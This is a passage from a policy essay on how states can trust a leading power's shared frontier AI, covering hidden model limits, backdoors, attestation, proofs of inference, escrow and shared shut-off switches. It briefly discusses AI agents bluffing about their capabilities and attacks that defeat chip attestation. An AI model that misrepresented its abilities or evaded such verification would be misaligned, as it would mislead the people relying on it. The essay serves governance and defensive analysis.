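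Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was low for most lemons but high for a third of them. With six lemons in ten, a participant who picked a high-scoring system had a 67% chance of a good one, against 40% for a blind choice. The scores helped people choose much better when there were three or six lemons, but helped less when there were nine, because most of the high-scoring systems were then lemons. An imperfect test likewise helps partners least where cheating is most common.

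Participants without any information did not follow the theory closely. They used the AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. A suspicious partner may therefore turn down good offers, and a trusting one may keep accepting bad ones. Participants who had full information about every system handed only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, which cost them around 20% of their potential earnings. Proof of quality may therefore not fully restore a partner's lost trust.

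The results partly support Akerlof's argument about buyers, but the experiment could not test whether honest sellers leave, because Erlei and colleagues kept the price of using the AI fixed and had no real sellers. The participants were also individuals earning small sums, whereas a government has advisers and more time.

### When would a leading power prefer honesty?

A leading power that cares only about its own gain will be honest if

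q × L > s

where q is the chance that partners catch it cheating, L is what it would lose if they did, and s is what it saves by supplying a hollow share. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, reaches a similar condition for AI agents that advertise their skills to one another. An agent will describe itself honestly if keeping up a bluff, through tests and repeated dealings, costs more than the bluff gains. His argument is theoretical and he reports no new measurements.

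In the example above, s is 40. Suppose that a trusting partner renews the deal every year for a concession worth 60, so that an honest power earns 10 a year. If the power values each year's earnings at nine-tenths of the previous year's, its future earnings from the deal are worth 90 today. It would lose those 90 if the partner caught it cheating and left. The power therefore does better by being honest only if the partner has more than a 44% chance (40/90) of catching it in any one year.

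Exposure matters more when other partners are watching. If ten partners have the same deal and all would leave after one of them caught the power cheating, L is 900, and a chance of detection of just over 4% is enough to protect any one of them. A leading power that cheats one partner risks its reputation with the rest only if the victim finds out, makes the discovery public and persuades the others. A 2% chance of detection each year, roughly what the 50 years it took to prove the Crypto AG case would suggest, would not deter the power in either case.

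These figures also assume that a cheated partner can take back its concession and leave. A partner that has closed its laboratories in exchange for the share cannot quickly reopen them. Once it has given up the 60, a hollow share worth 20 is still better than nothing, so it may stay even after discovering the deception. L is then close to zero for that partner, and the leading power's only reason to be honest is how others would react.

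### Safety, theft and advantage look alike

A partner that discovers a limit on its share still has to work out why the limit is there. A leading power might refuse to help others design AI chips because it fears they would build dangerous systems, because it fears spies would steal the model, or because it wants to stay ahead. The partner sees the same refusal in each case and will probably hear the same explanation, since a power that wants an advantage has good reason to cite safety.

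A sincere government's safety explanation does little to convince a partner, mainly because an insincere government can give the same explanation and lose nothing by it. Suppose the partner starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a government is sincere, and that sincere governments would give a safety reason 95% of the time and self-interested ones 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, hearing the reason raises the partner's estimate only to 31%. If self-interested governments gave it only 30% of the time, the estimate would rise to 58%.

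Anthropic justified the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 on safety grounds, but outsiders disagreed about the company's motive. The Batch article *Open platforms beat power plays* accused it of using "safety" arguments to hinder potential competitors. Both accounts could be true, because refusing to help others train frontier models slows both reckless developers and commercial rivals.

The government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was just as hard to interpret. Premium Times' *What is the controversy around Anthropic's new AI Model?* reported that the administration had clashed with Anthropic earlier in the year, and that some observers saw the order as part of a longer struggle over who controls AI. Anthropic said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. That could suggest that officials already knew the safeguards' limits and had some other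 reason to act, but it could equally suggest that they knew the safeguards well enough to recognise a serious hole.

A partner loses the same service whether a limit is meant to ensure safety or preserve a lead, but needs to know the motive to predict what will happen next. A safety limit should loosen as safeguards improve, while a limit meant to preserve a lead should tighten as the partner catches up, but this difference takes years to appear. The partner can get a clue sooner by checking whether the leading power applies the same limit to its own companies and to every model with the same ability. This clue is imperfect, since a government may have sound reasons to trust its own agencies with more than it allows foreigners.

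A sincere government also cannot always show its best evidence, because the details might help the people it fears. So a government with good reasons to withhold something may look no better than one acting in bad faith, and its partner may start to doubt what it did share as well.

### Repeated dealings and commercial interest

The lemons argument is strongest for a single sale between strangers, but states already know each other. Akerlof himself listed brand names among the things that keep markets working, because disappointed customers can buy less in future. In the India of his time, new ventures turned to established firms called managing agencies, whose reputations reassured investors.

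A working relationship can also survive a political shock. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that trust between European and American cybersecurity specialists remained strong after the June order because of years of joint operations and shared intelligence. European and other allied governments varied more in their reactions when Washington showed that it could cut off access at once. A long alliance therefore gives partners reason to trust the kinds of conduct they have been able to observe, but less reason to trust a promise about a model that only one side can inspect.

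Commercial interest more directly discourages the United States from offering hollow deals. In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Anton Leicht, an AI expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that the United States wants lasting demand for its technology and gains little from one quick sale. Countries that were sold a useless package might build their own systems or buy Chinese ones later. He expected China to need a few more years before it could export a full alternative, mainly because it could not make enough chips, so the United States had good reason to win satisfied customers first.

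Chinese models already put some pressure on American suppliers. In *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Leicht told Axios that they would be an attractive back-up for some uses, especially when users can download the weights. The article also cites a January estimate by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that China was roughly six months behind the American frontier. If a partner can get a free model that is six months behind, it will quickly notice when a leading power offers something worse.

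This pressure protects some of a partner's interests better than others. A customer will notice a useless product, but may not notice one that is slightly worse than the provider's best. Leicht also thinks many governments misunderstand what they need, which makes them poor judges of what they receive. He advises the United States to offer "meaningful freedom within the US ecosystem, but no breakout to Chinese solutions". A partner could get excellent service on those terms and still lack the independence it thought it was buying.

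Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* describes how sellers can make it expensive for buyers to leave. A contract may require the buyer to use only the seller's models, or the seller may install chips that run its own models especially well. Leicht observes that a country that buys a data centre is largely stuck with it. Competition makes a supplier behave well, but it is strongest before the sale because the sale itself weakens it.

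European companies show how weak the threat of leaving can be. According to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, written while the two models were still unavailable, most were putting performance and fast adoption ahead of independence. The EU estimates that it gets over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property from foreign suppliers. The companies' choice may be sensible, since a better model this year can be worth a small risk of losing it. But if customers stay after a complete shutdown, a leading power has little reason to expect them to leave over a model that is a few points worse than promised.

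The leading power's own companies can also object, as American companies did after the June order. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argued that the order undercut the government's own plan to export American AI by refusing foreigners the best models. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned American developers that the government could suspend their flagship products with little notice. These companies are powerful, and their objections help partners when a cut-off is visible and expensive. They would have much less reason to resist a hidden weakening of the export version, which would not hurt American users and might go unnoticed.

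A partner may do well to accept a share that it suspects is hollow. In the worked example, a partner with a 30% belief values the share at 44, so it should refuse to give up 60 for it but should accept if it has to give up only 30. The Decoder reported a statement, published by the Science Media Center, in which Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute said that Europe would not be able to build models that compete with Mythos or Fable 5. If he is right, an inferior American model may be the best that Europe can get. The lemons problem hardly affects an ordinary subscription to a hosted model, which costs little and is easy to cancel. It is most serious for grand bargains, in which a state gives up its own programme or follows another's policy in return for a share it cannot inspect.

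### When the lead becomes decisive

All of these checks assume that the leading power will keep needing its partners. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what happens if it does not, and asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy their sovereignty. The paper is especially concerned with a decisive strategic advantage, which would let the United States get its way across all forms of power and keep that position indefinitely. It stresses that such an advantage may never be possible.

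Two of their problems apply to partners by analogy. The "power shift" problem is that a penalty that deters a country today may look trivial once AI has made that country far richer and stronger. The "type shift" problem is that a government's intentions can change, either because different people take office or because the same people behave differently once they have overwhelming power. A partner could therefore correctly judge that today's government is sincere and still be wrong to rely on its promise.

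In Patell and Guest's model, a promise of restraint is credible only if the country would lose at least as much by breaking it as an aggressive government would gain. This is the same as the condition for honest sharing, except that detection is certain, because adversaries would notice an attack on their sovereignty. Spending money in advance does not make the promise credible, because a restrained government would spend it to reassure others and an aggressive one would spend it to keep them calm until it had its advantage. Similarly, building an expensive data centre in a partner's capital does not show that a leading power is honest, since a power that wanted the partner to be dependent would build one too.

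A decisive lead would weaken some checks on hollow sharing faster than others. A bad reputation does less harm to a power that expects fewer future dealings. If the leading power in the earlier example expected to need its partner for only two more years, its future earnings from the deal would be worth 17, less than the 40 it would save by cheating, so it would gain from cheating even if it were certain to be caught. Commercial pressure would fade when no rival could offer anything comparable. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* notes that limits on chip exports could also stop allies from building alternatives. American companies would still want foreign customers, but a government whose economy was growing very fast might care less about their complaints. A partner with no other supplier would also be more willing to accept a poor share, so its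 acceptance would no longer be evidence of the share's quality.

The comparison with adversaries has limits. A country gains far more from dominating a rival than from sending an ally a second-rate model, so a smaller penalty might be enough to keep it honest with the ally. But the leading power also has less reason to reassure an ally, who can usually do no worse than withdraw from the deal, than an adversary who might start a war if it fears for its survival.

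Patell and Guest find reassurance easier under more realistic assumptions, in which adversaries doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would abuse that advantage. They also think that the lead might be temporary, and that destroying its reputation would harm even a dominant country. This is moderately good news for a partner, which needs to be only 50% confident in the worked example. A leading power that is unsure of its lead has to allow that it may need its partners again. That uncertainty also gives partners a reason to bargain early, before they have given up their own programmes and while the leading power still expects to want something from them.

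## What arrangements would partners not have to take on trust?

A partner can partly protect itself against hollow compliance without relying on the leading power's good faith. No single arrangement secures quality, continuity and independence together, so the partner has to combine several.

### Weights on the partner's own computers

The developer can copy the weights, and the software that runs them, to a data centre in the partner state, where the partner's staff operate the model. Nobody abroad can then switch the model off or change it overnight. The partner can also run checks that need the weights, such as scanning for backdoors or briefly training the model to recover an ability that the developer may have suppressed.

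A partner's copy of a model starts to go out of date as soon as it arrives. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put openly released models more than six months behind closed ones, though they also mention a gap of only three months for some abilities. They expect the gap to grow because security agencies will press developers not to publish models that others could turn into weapons. Licences can also limit what a partner does with its copy. Meta's licence for Llama, for instance, rules out most military uses.

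A partner may need foreign permission even for hardware it owns. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, requiring licences for more shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the law firm Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Some conditions also apply after delivery. The owner of a large data centre that holds such chips must get a licence if the centre later starts serving companies based in China. A state subject to these controls could keep running the model it had, but it might struggle to buy the chips for a bigger one.

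The leading power gives up the ability to recall the model, and each extra copy is another that could be stolen. If ten partners each have an independent 2% chance a year of losing the file, the chance that at least one of them loses it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Leicht, in an essay advising middle powers on importing AI, recommends high-security domestic data centres only for national security work, under contracts with the developers. That would keep the number of copies small.

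A sealed copy would reduce the risk of theft. The developer would encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could unlock them, in a protected part of the hardware that the partner's staff cannot read. The partner would control the building and the power supply but could not copy the model, search it for a backdoor or retrain it. If the key expired every month, the leading power could again shut the model off by not renewing it, so the partner would need a key that does not expire.

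### Showing which model is running

Attestation lets a partner check the identity of a model on somebody else's computers. It works roughly as follows:

1. The provider and the partner agree on a fingerprint, a short number that a computer calculates from the weights and the surrounding software. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint.
2. At the factory, the chip maker puts a secret key into each chip. It also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's digital signatures.
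3. The chip loads the model into a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter, and calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded.
4. The partner sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the fingerprint and a fresh encryption key.
5. The partner checks the signature and compares the fingerprints. The random number shows that the reply is not a recording, and the encryption key lets the partner send its questions directly to the protected area.

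This takes little of the provider's computing power. In 2024 benchmark tests on Nvidia's H100 chip, it slowed typical requests to a language model by less than a tenth. The provider must also reveal enough about its software for the partner to know what the fingerprint stands for, which many companies would resist.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested that states could use such protected areas to confirm that the model they evaluate is the one another state has deployed. They warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. In October 2025, university researchers supported this warning by publishing an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they stole signing keys from Intel and AMD processors, which also undermined attestation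 of the Nvidia chips paired with them. The provider of a hosted model always has physical access to its own servers. The partner must also trust the chip maker, and most AI chips come from American companies subject to American law.

A cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model) removes the need to trust the chip. The provider first commits to a fingerprint of the weights. It then answers the partner's question and produces a proof that weights with that fingerprint turn that question into that answer. The partner can check the proof without seeing the weights.

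The check can be much quicker than the original calculation because of shortcuts like the following. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. To check that two tables A and B, each with n rows and n columns, multiply to give C, a tester can pick a random column of numbers r and see whether

A(Br) = Cr

A wrong C will almost always fail the check. If n is 4,000, ordinary multiplication takes about 64 billion steps and the check takes about 48 million. Proof systems use related methods, with extra steps that keep the weights secret.

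Those extra steps make proofs slow to produce. zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, took up to 15 minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, and the largest models are far bigger. A provider could not prove every answer at that speed, but it could save a record of each one and prove those that the partner picks later. If the provider had sent 10% of requests to a weaker model, proofs of about 30 randomly chosen answers would give a 95% chance of catching it. At 1%, the partner would need about 300 proofs, which would take 75 hours at 15 minutes each. The partner could also choose only answers about vaccine design if it suspected a weakness there.

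A proof shows which model ran, but not whether the leading power has a better one. It also wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because the backdoor would be part of the weights whose fingerprint the partner accepted. These techniques would not keep the service running. Either could have exposed the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, but only if the agreed fingerprint had covered the added instructions, steering vectors and extra weights as well as the original model.

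### A clause promising the same model

A parity clause would promise the partner the same model that the leading power's own agencies use. This sets a standard of quality, which a pledge of "our most advanced AI" leaves undefined. A careful clause would cover the filters as well as the weights, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model but differ in what they will do. It would also cover models that the developer uses internally, because a company could otherwise withhold its best model as long as no agency officially used it. Finally, it would set a deadline for delivery.

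Attestation would let partners check compliance with part of the clause. An agency in the leading power and a ministry in the partner state could each obtain a signed fingerprint from the service it uses, and auditors from both countries could compare them. Equal fingerprints would show that the two services matched, but the agency could still have a second service that it had not disclosed.

Only access to people and buildings could help partners find out whether the leading power is hiding a stronger model. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technical tools that do not yet exist, and that interviews and whistleblower programmes can test many kinds of claim. Seconded staff could also help. Insiders exposed Crypto AG, whereas dismantling one of its machines did not, and a partner's engineer working in the leading power's laboratory would have a fair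 chance of hearing about a stronger model.

Britain tried something similar with the Chinese company Huawei. From 2010, Huawei paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where British staff with security clearance examined the equipment it sold to telephone networks. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the risks. Among other difficulties, the staff could not confirm that the equipment ran the source code they had read. Inspectors of an AI model would have the same problem without attestation.

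The leading power would give up a lot, because it would have to share each advance or keep it from its own officials. Intelligence agencies would demand an exemption, and a broad one for classified work would leave the partner unprotected where the difference in quality is likely to be largest. No state is publicly known to have accepted such a clause for AI. A version covering only civilian ministries would be easier to agree on and to inspect.

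### Weights in escrow

Small software companies sometimes deposit their source code with a neutral agent at a customer's request, and the agent releases it to the customer if the company fails. A leading power could similarly deposit a model's weights in a third country, on terms that would release them to a partner if hosted access stopped. The partner would keep the convenience of hosted access until then.

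The depositor need not trust a single agent, because it can encrypt the weights and split the key among several states by a method called secret sharing. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The depositor draws the line f(x) = 7 + 3x and gives the holders its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it meets the vertical axis at 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can meet the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps round, and they can set other thresholds, such as three holders out of five.

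Escrow can also be hollow, because the depositor could hand over an old model or a file that does not run. The escrow agent should run each deposited model, compare its fingerprint with that of the live service, and repeat this whenever the service changes. The partner also needs idle chips to run the released copy. The deposit may need an export licence, which is easier to get while relations are good than during a dispute.

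The release condition is hard to set. If an escrow agreement had covered Fable 5 and released the weights after 14 days without service, partners would have received them on 26 June 2026. Anthropic restored the service on 1 July, but nobody could have taken the weights back. A longer wait would avoid that but leave hospitals without the model for longer. Escrow is less of a burden on the leading power than handing out copies, because it has only one site to guard and gives nothing away unless the service stops.

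### Guarantees of access

A leading power could promise in writing not to cut a partner off. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, urges the United States to reassure Europe by guaranteeing access to its technology. He thinks fears of a cutoff are overblown. The June order was a hasty reaction to an alleged jailbreak, he argues, and Washington has ways to coerce allies that would harm its own companies less. But the fears push Europeans towards other suppliers, so a guarantee would serve American interests.

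When Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, his main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models. According to Reiners, he came home without even an informal promise. France, however, had obtained informal assurances that members would not have to copy American controls on chip exports. The United States was therefore willing to reassure Europeans about export controls, but not about their continued access to its technology.

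A guarantee is stronger if a minister cannot break it with a letter. In 2024 the United States changed its rules to exempt much of its defence trade with Britain and Australia from licensing, and published a list of technologies the exemption did not cover. With a similar exemption for AI models, officials would have to change the regulation before they could repeat the June order, and partners could read the exceptions in advance. The administration has not published its framework for frontier models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that it is unclear whether the framework rules out sharing the models with foreign governments.

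Other proposals make the guarantee part of an exchange. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance on a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026, discusses "assured access" to frontier AI in return for safety and security commitments. The memo says this may fail because many countries do not consider the United States a credible long-term partner, and because U.S. assurances would have to survive a change of administration. It concludes that without trust, assurances matter less than what each side can do to the other. India has data that Washington wants and Brazil has energy, but many states have nothing comparable. A state may also be able to use such leverage only once, because the supplier will then look for alternatives.

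Leicht wants governments to negotiate framework agreements in which a partner provides a site and support for data centres, and the developer guarantees capacity and terms for the whole economy. He sorts the risks into rising prices and weaker products, throttling of supply by the exporter, and a complete cut-off. Being able to change suppliers protects a buyer from rising prices and weaker products. Throttling is harder to prevent by contract, because an exporter can always claim to be short of computing power. He accepts that no importer can eliminate the risk of a cut-off.

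### A stop that is not a weapon

All these arrangements make it harder to stop a model, even when it should be stopped. After Amazon's jailbreak report in June, Anthropic was able to add a new classifier to its hosted service, but it would have needed the owners' agreement to add one to copies in foreign data centres. If a model turned out to give real help with biological weapons, a guarantee of uninterrupted service would be reckless, and so would an escrow agreement that released the weights because someone had stopped the service for that reason.

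A provider can block a thief who uses a partner's stolen password, but it cannot disable a stolen copy of the weights from its own computers. The risk of weight theft is therefore a good reason to limit the number of copies and guard them well, but not by itself a reason to keep hosted access revocable.

One compromise is a switch that needs several states' consent. The Thor nuclear missiles based in England around 1960 could be launched only if British and American officers both turned their keys. For AI, Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that could sit beside an AI chip and control what it may do, inside a casing that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. They thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Such a processor could require signatures from three out of five states before stopping a model.

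The drafters would have to decide what happens when the states disagree. If the chips run until enough states vote to stop them, a deadlock leaves a dangerous model running, but if the chips need a new permit every month, a deadlock cuts off the AI that an ally's hospitals depend on. Shared control also works only for computers outside the leading power's territory. An American company will obey an order from its own government, as Anthropic did within hours, whatever agreements its foreign customers have signed.

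Limits on time and scope look more workable. The leading power could stop a model on its own authority for seven days, for any reason it considered urgent. The stop would then lapse unless a panel from several states had seen the evidence and agreed to extend it. States suspected of misuse would have no vote. During the stop, the leading power's own agencies and companies would also lose the model, but everyone would keep the previous version.

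These rules would have permitted the June order on its first day. By 19 June, the United States would have had to show the panel its evidence, and Anthropic could have presented its finding that eight other models produced the same exploit. Restoring Mythos 5 only to selected American organisations on 26 June would have broken the rule of equal treatment. Keeping the previous version in service, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8, also reduces the loss from a stop, so the leading power gains less leverage from being able to order one.

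Equal treatment may sometimes be the wrong rule, because a model might be safe in a well-guarded American laboratory but unsafe in a foreign ministry that spies have penetrated. The panel could examine such a claim by comparing security at the two sites, though some of the evidence might be secret.

A panel can judge whether a danger is real and whether the leading power has treated equally dangerous models alike, but it cannot reliably judge why a government acted when it did. Researchers keep finding ways past the safeguards of every advanced model, so a government that wants to put pressure on a partner can usually find a genuine flaw to cite. The record over several years would be better evidence of motive. If the leading power acted on such flaws during trade disputes but tolerated them at other times, the panel would have reason to refuse an extension. Requiring the leading power to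 compensate partners for each stop would also help. A government that believes a model is dangerous should be willing to pay, while one that is applying pressure would have to weigh the payment against what it hoped to gain.

Checking a model's safety before partners depend on it would prevent some disputes. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes that a neutral technical body set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that authorised auditors certify models from every country. He aims to stop the United States and China banning each other's models, but partners would also benefit because a certificate would make it harder to defend a sudden claim that a model is unsafe. The certificate could not cover flaws discovered later.

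McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* that Canada has suggested an international board for advanced technology. The proposal is based on the Financial Stability Board, through which governments coordinate financial regulation. The Financial Stability Board cannot bind its members, so a similar board could review evidence about a dangerous AI model but could not order Washington to restore a service.

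### Building a model with other states

A partner that helps to train a model can see the data and the methods, which protects it much better against a hidden loyalty than any test of a finished product. Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI skills, build frontier models together. They compare four strategies and argue that countries importing closed models can be cut off, open models lag behind, and national champions duplicate one another's spending. Only a multinational partnership gets their best mark for competitiveness, sovereignty and cost, but they wrote the memo to promote one.

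They argue that it makes sense for countries to share the cost of training a model, because that cost is the same for one country or twenty, while the cost of using the model grows with the number of users. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. They cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as joint projects that worked.

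Leicht thinks middle powers are extremely unlikely to reach the frontier. The most ambitious projects outside the two leading powers aim for the computing capacity America had a year earlier. He does not expect a new method to remove the need for scale, because searching for one takes scale too. He also fears that a government that has spent hundreds of millions on a national champion will be slow to admit failure and may force its ministries to use a poor product.

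The blueprint's own figures partly support his objection. If the cost of a leading training run rises from $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion in three years, it multiplies by about 2.4 every year, so a partnership that took an extra year to agree on its budget would need more than twice the money to reach the same position. By the memo's count, the G7 countries other than the United States together had advanced chips equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100s in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States. The memo cites the French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek as proof that clever design can make up for spending, but it describes their models as below the frontier, though comparable.

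The two sides are closer than they appear, because Leicht would also have allies keep a weaker model as a fallback. A joint model that stayed a year behind would still give its members continuity and considerable independence. They would still have to buy chips from Nvidia, and would need rules to stop the member hosting the computers from becoming a smaller version of the leading power. The leading power would lose customers and influence. According to the Stanford memo, Washington might treat an independent set of suppliers as a threat and offer individual countries separate deals to stop one from forming.

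### A second supplier

A partner can protect itself more cheaply by setting up its software so that it can switch models. Leicht recommends contracts with several developers and data centres in several places, connected by software that the partner controls. A plan for switching may fail if nobody has rehearsed it. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that Europe does not have to give up American technology, but that critical organisations need alternatives they have tested.

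A second provider's nationality matters more than its quality. Suppose each of two American providers has a 2% chance a year of failing independently, and there is a 3% chance a year that the US government will order both to cut off service. A ministry that uses one provider has about a 4.9% chance a year of losing it. If it uses both, the chance of losing both is about 3.04%, almost all of it due to the government order. If the second provider were in another country and had an independent 4.9% risk, the chance of losing both would be about 0.24%.

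China is the obvious choice for many partners because its developers publish model weights. Reiners considers models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi comparable in performance to American ones and much cheaper to run. A partner that downloads a copy can keep using it, but should not assume that this makes it independent, since CrowdStrike found political bias in DeepSeek's code.

Future Chinese models may not be available on the same terms. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and restricting them to approved users. Leicht had asked what would keep Chinese companies publishing their models once other countries depended on them. The US State Department has also told embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models, but MacCarthy doubts that other countries will give them up when American models "might vanish overnight". Using models from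 both China and the United States may be safer than relying on either alone, but a partner would do well to download the Chinese models it needs while it can.

### What Europe and Canada have done

The European Commission and the Canadian government announced sovereignty plans a day apart in the first week of June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). The later order against Fable 5 strengthened policies that already existed. In April the Commission had awarded cloud contracts worth up to €180 million to four European providers so that it would not depend on a single provider.

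According to *Η ψηφιακή κυριαρχία της Ευρώπης*, on the Cypriot news site Philenews, the June package includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act that aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. The act would also set levels of sovereignty that public bodies could require of a cloud service. TechCentral.ie's *The price of our digital sovereignty* reports a study's estimate that the act could cost between €35.6 billion and €233 billion from 2027 to 2036. An association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for the study, which did not estimate the value of the security that the act might bring.

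Canada is investing more directly in a company. On 29 October it committed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere equity on commercial terms, alongside Nvidia, the telephone company Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Cohere will get the money in stages. It promised to keep its headquarters in Canada and to put at least C$1.7 billion into computing infrastructure by 2030, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*.

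The investment was part of a C$7 billion funding round that valued Cohere at C$35.7 billion, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026), an AFP report, which makes the government's stake about 4.5%. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said in BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake* that the stake gave the country "a seat at the table". A planned C$500 million fund will take stakes in smaller companies. The promise to keep the headquarters in Canada probably protects the country more than the shares do. The whole round, roughly US$5 billion, is less than Abecassis and colleagues projected a single leading computing cluster would cost in 2026, so Cohere is better placed to supply a fallback than a frontier model.

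Canada and the EU (2026) agreed to work together on cloud services, computing, data and models at their summit in Montréal on 30 October. Canada also became the 39th state in EuroHPC, a European programme for buying supercomputers jointly that has a budget of €8.2 billion. According to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*, Canadian researchers and companies will be able to apply for time on Jupiter in Germany, the fifth most powerful supercomputer in the world. Canada is building its own public AI supercomputer for C$890 million. The EU also wants to raise €30 billion, mostly from private investors, for seven very large AI data centres, and asked for bids by 12 November. These are steps towards joint development, but so far Canada and the EU are sharing computers and have not committed to training a frontier model together.

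Some European governments have moved away from American suppliers in less ambitious ways. France plans to take state services off Microsoft's and Zoom's platforms. The Netherlands blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, which helps run the country's digital identity system, and confirmed the ban on 13 October, according to Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus*. The Dutch government acted on what a future owner might have to do, although nobody had found that American authorities had sought the system's data.

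### Washington's reply

Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs and the architect of Pax Silica, made the American case against such programmes in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* on 23 June, while Fable 5 was still off. He opposed the United Nations' idea that every country should have a minimum of its own computers, data and models. He argued that if forty governments each built a national champion, they would produce forty copies of last year's technology in markets too small to support them. He thought they would do better to specialise and trade with partners they trust. He pointed out that the United States has no major maker of 5G equipment, and that its companies bought radios from allies and built profitable services using them.

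Helberg makes a good argument about cost, and Leicht's is much the same. But the 5G comparison leaves out what worries partners. A radio mast keeps working after its maker and buyer fall out, at least until it needs parts or updates, whereas a provider can shut off a hosted model the same day. American companies buying 5G equipment could also choose among suppliers in several friendly countries, none of which had much power to coerce the United States. Helberg did not mention the June shutdown or offer partners any protection against another.

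In a cable of 23 November that Reuters saw, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to object by 19 December to the EU's proposed act and to a French security certificate for cloud services. He argued that both effectively shut American companies out of sensitive projects. The Commission replied that its proposal remains open to like-minded partners. Bosticco (2026), in *Why the United States Needs Europe*, advises Washington to give allies a stake in building the technology instead of exploiting their dependence.

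### Choosing a combination

A partner that mainly fears a cut-off would do best to hold a local copy of one model and keep a tested second supplier in another country. One that fears a secretly weakened service would gain more from attestation and a parity clause. Small states could pursue the cheaper arrangements now, since they need nobody's consent to change suppliers or download open weights.

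| Arrangement | Quality | Continuity | Independence | Main cost to the leading power | Who proposes or uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on the partner's hardware | Good at delivery, then ages | Strong while the chips last | Partner can search for hidden behaviour but not rule it out | Cannot recall the model; more risk of theft | Leicht, for security work |
| Attestation and proofs of inference | Shows which model ran, not whether it is the best | None | None | Some computing power and disclosure of software | Scher and Thiergart |
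| Parity clause with joint audits | Strong if auditors see every model in use | None | Some, as the leading power's agencies run the same model | Gives up a secret lead | No known agreement for AI |
| Weights in escrow | As good as the last deposit | Strong after release | Same as for a local copy | Another copy to guard | Buyers of commercial software |
| Shared or time-limited shut-off | None | Better, mainly for computers abroad | None | Slower response to danger | Thor missiles, as a precedent |
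| Guarantee of access | None unless it names a model | As strong as the law behind it | None | Loses leverage | Reiners; Leicht |
| Joint development | Probably behind the frontier | Strong, apart from chips | Strong | Loses customers and influence | Abecassis and colleagues |
| Second supplier | Competition and comparison help | Strong if it is in another country | Helps to reveal bias | Loses bargaining power | Leicht; Infosecurity Magazine |
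| Chinese open weights | Some months behind | Strong for copies already downloaded | Uncertain | The United States loses market share | Many companies already |
| National programme | Usually well behind | Strong, apart from chips | Strong | Loses customers | Canada, through Cohere |
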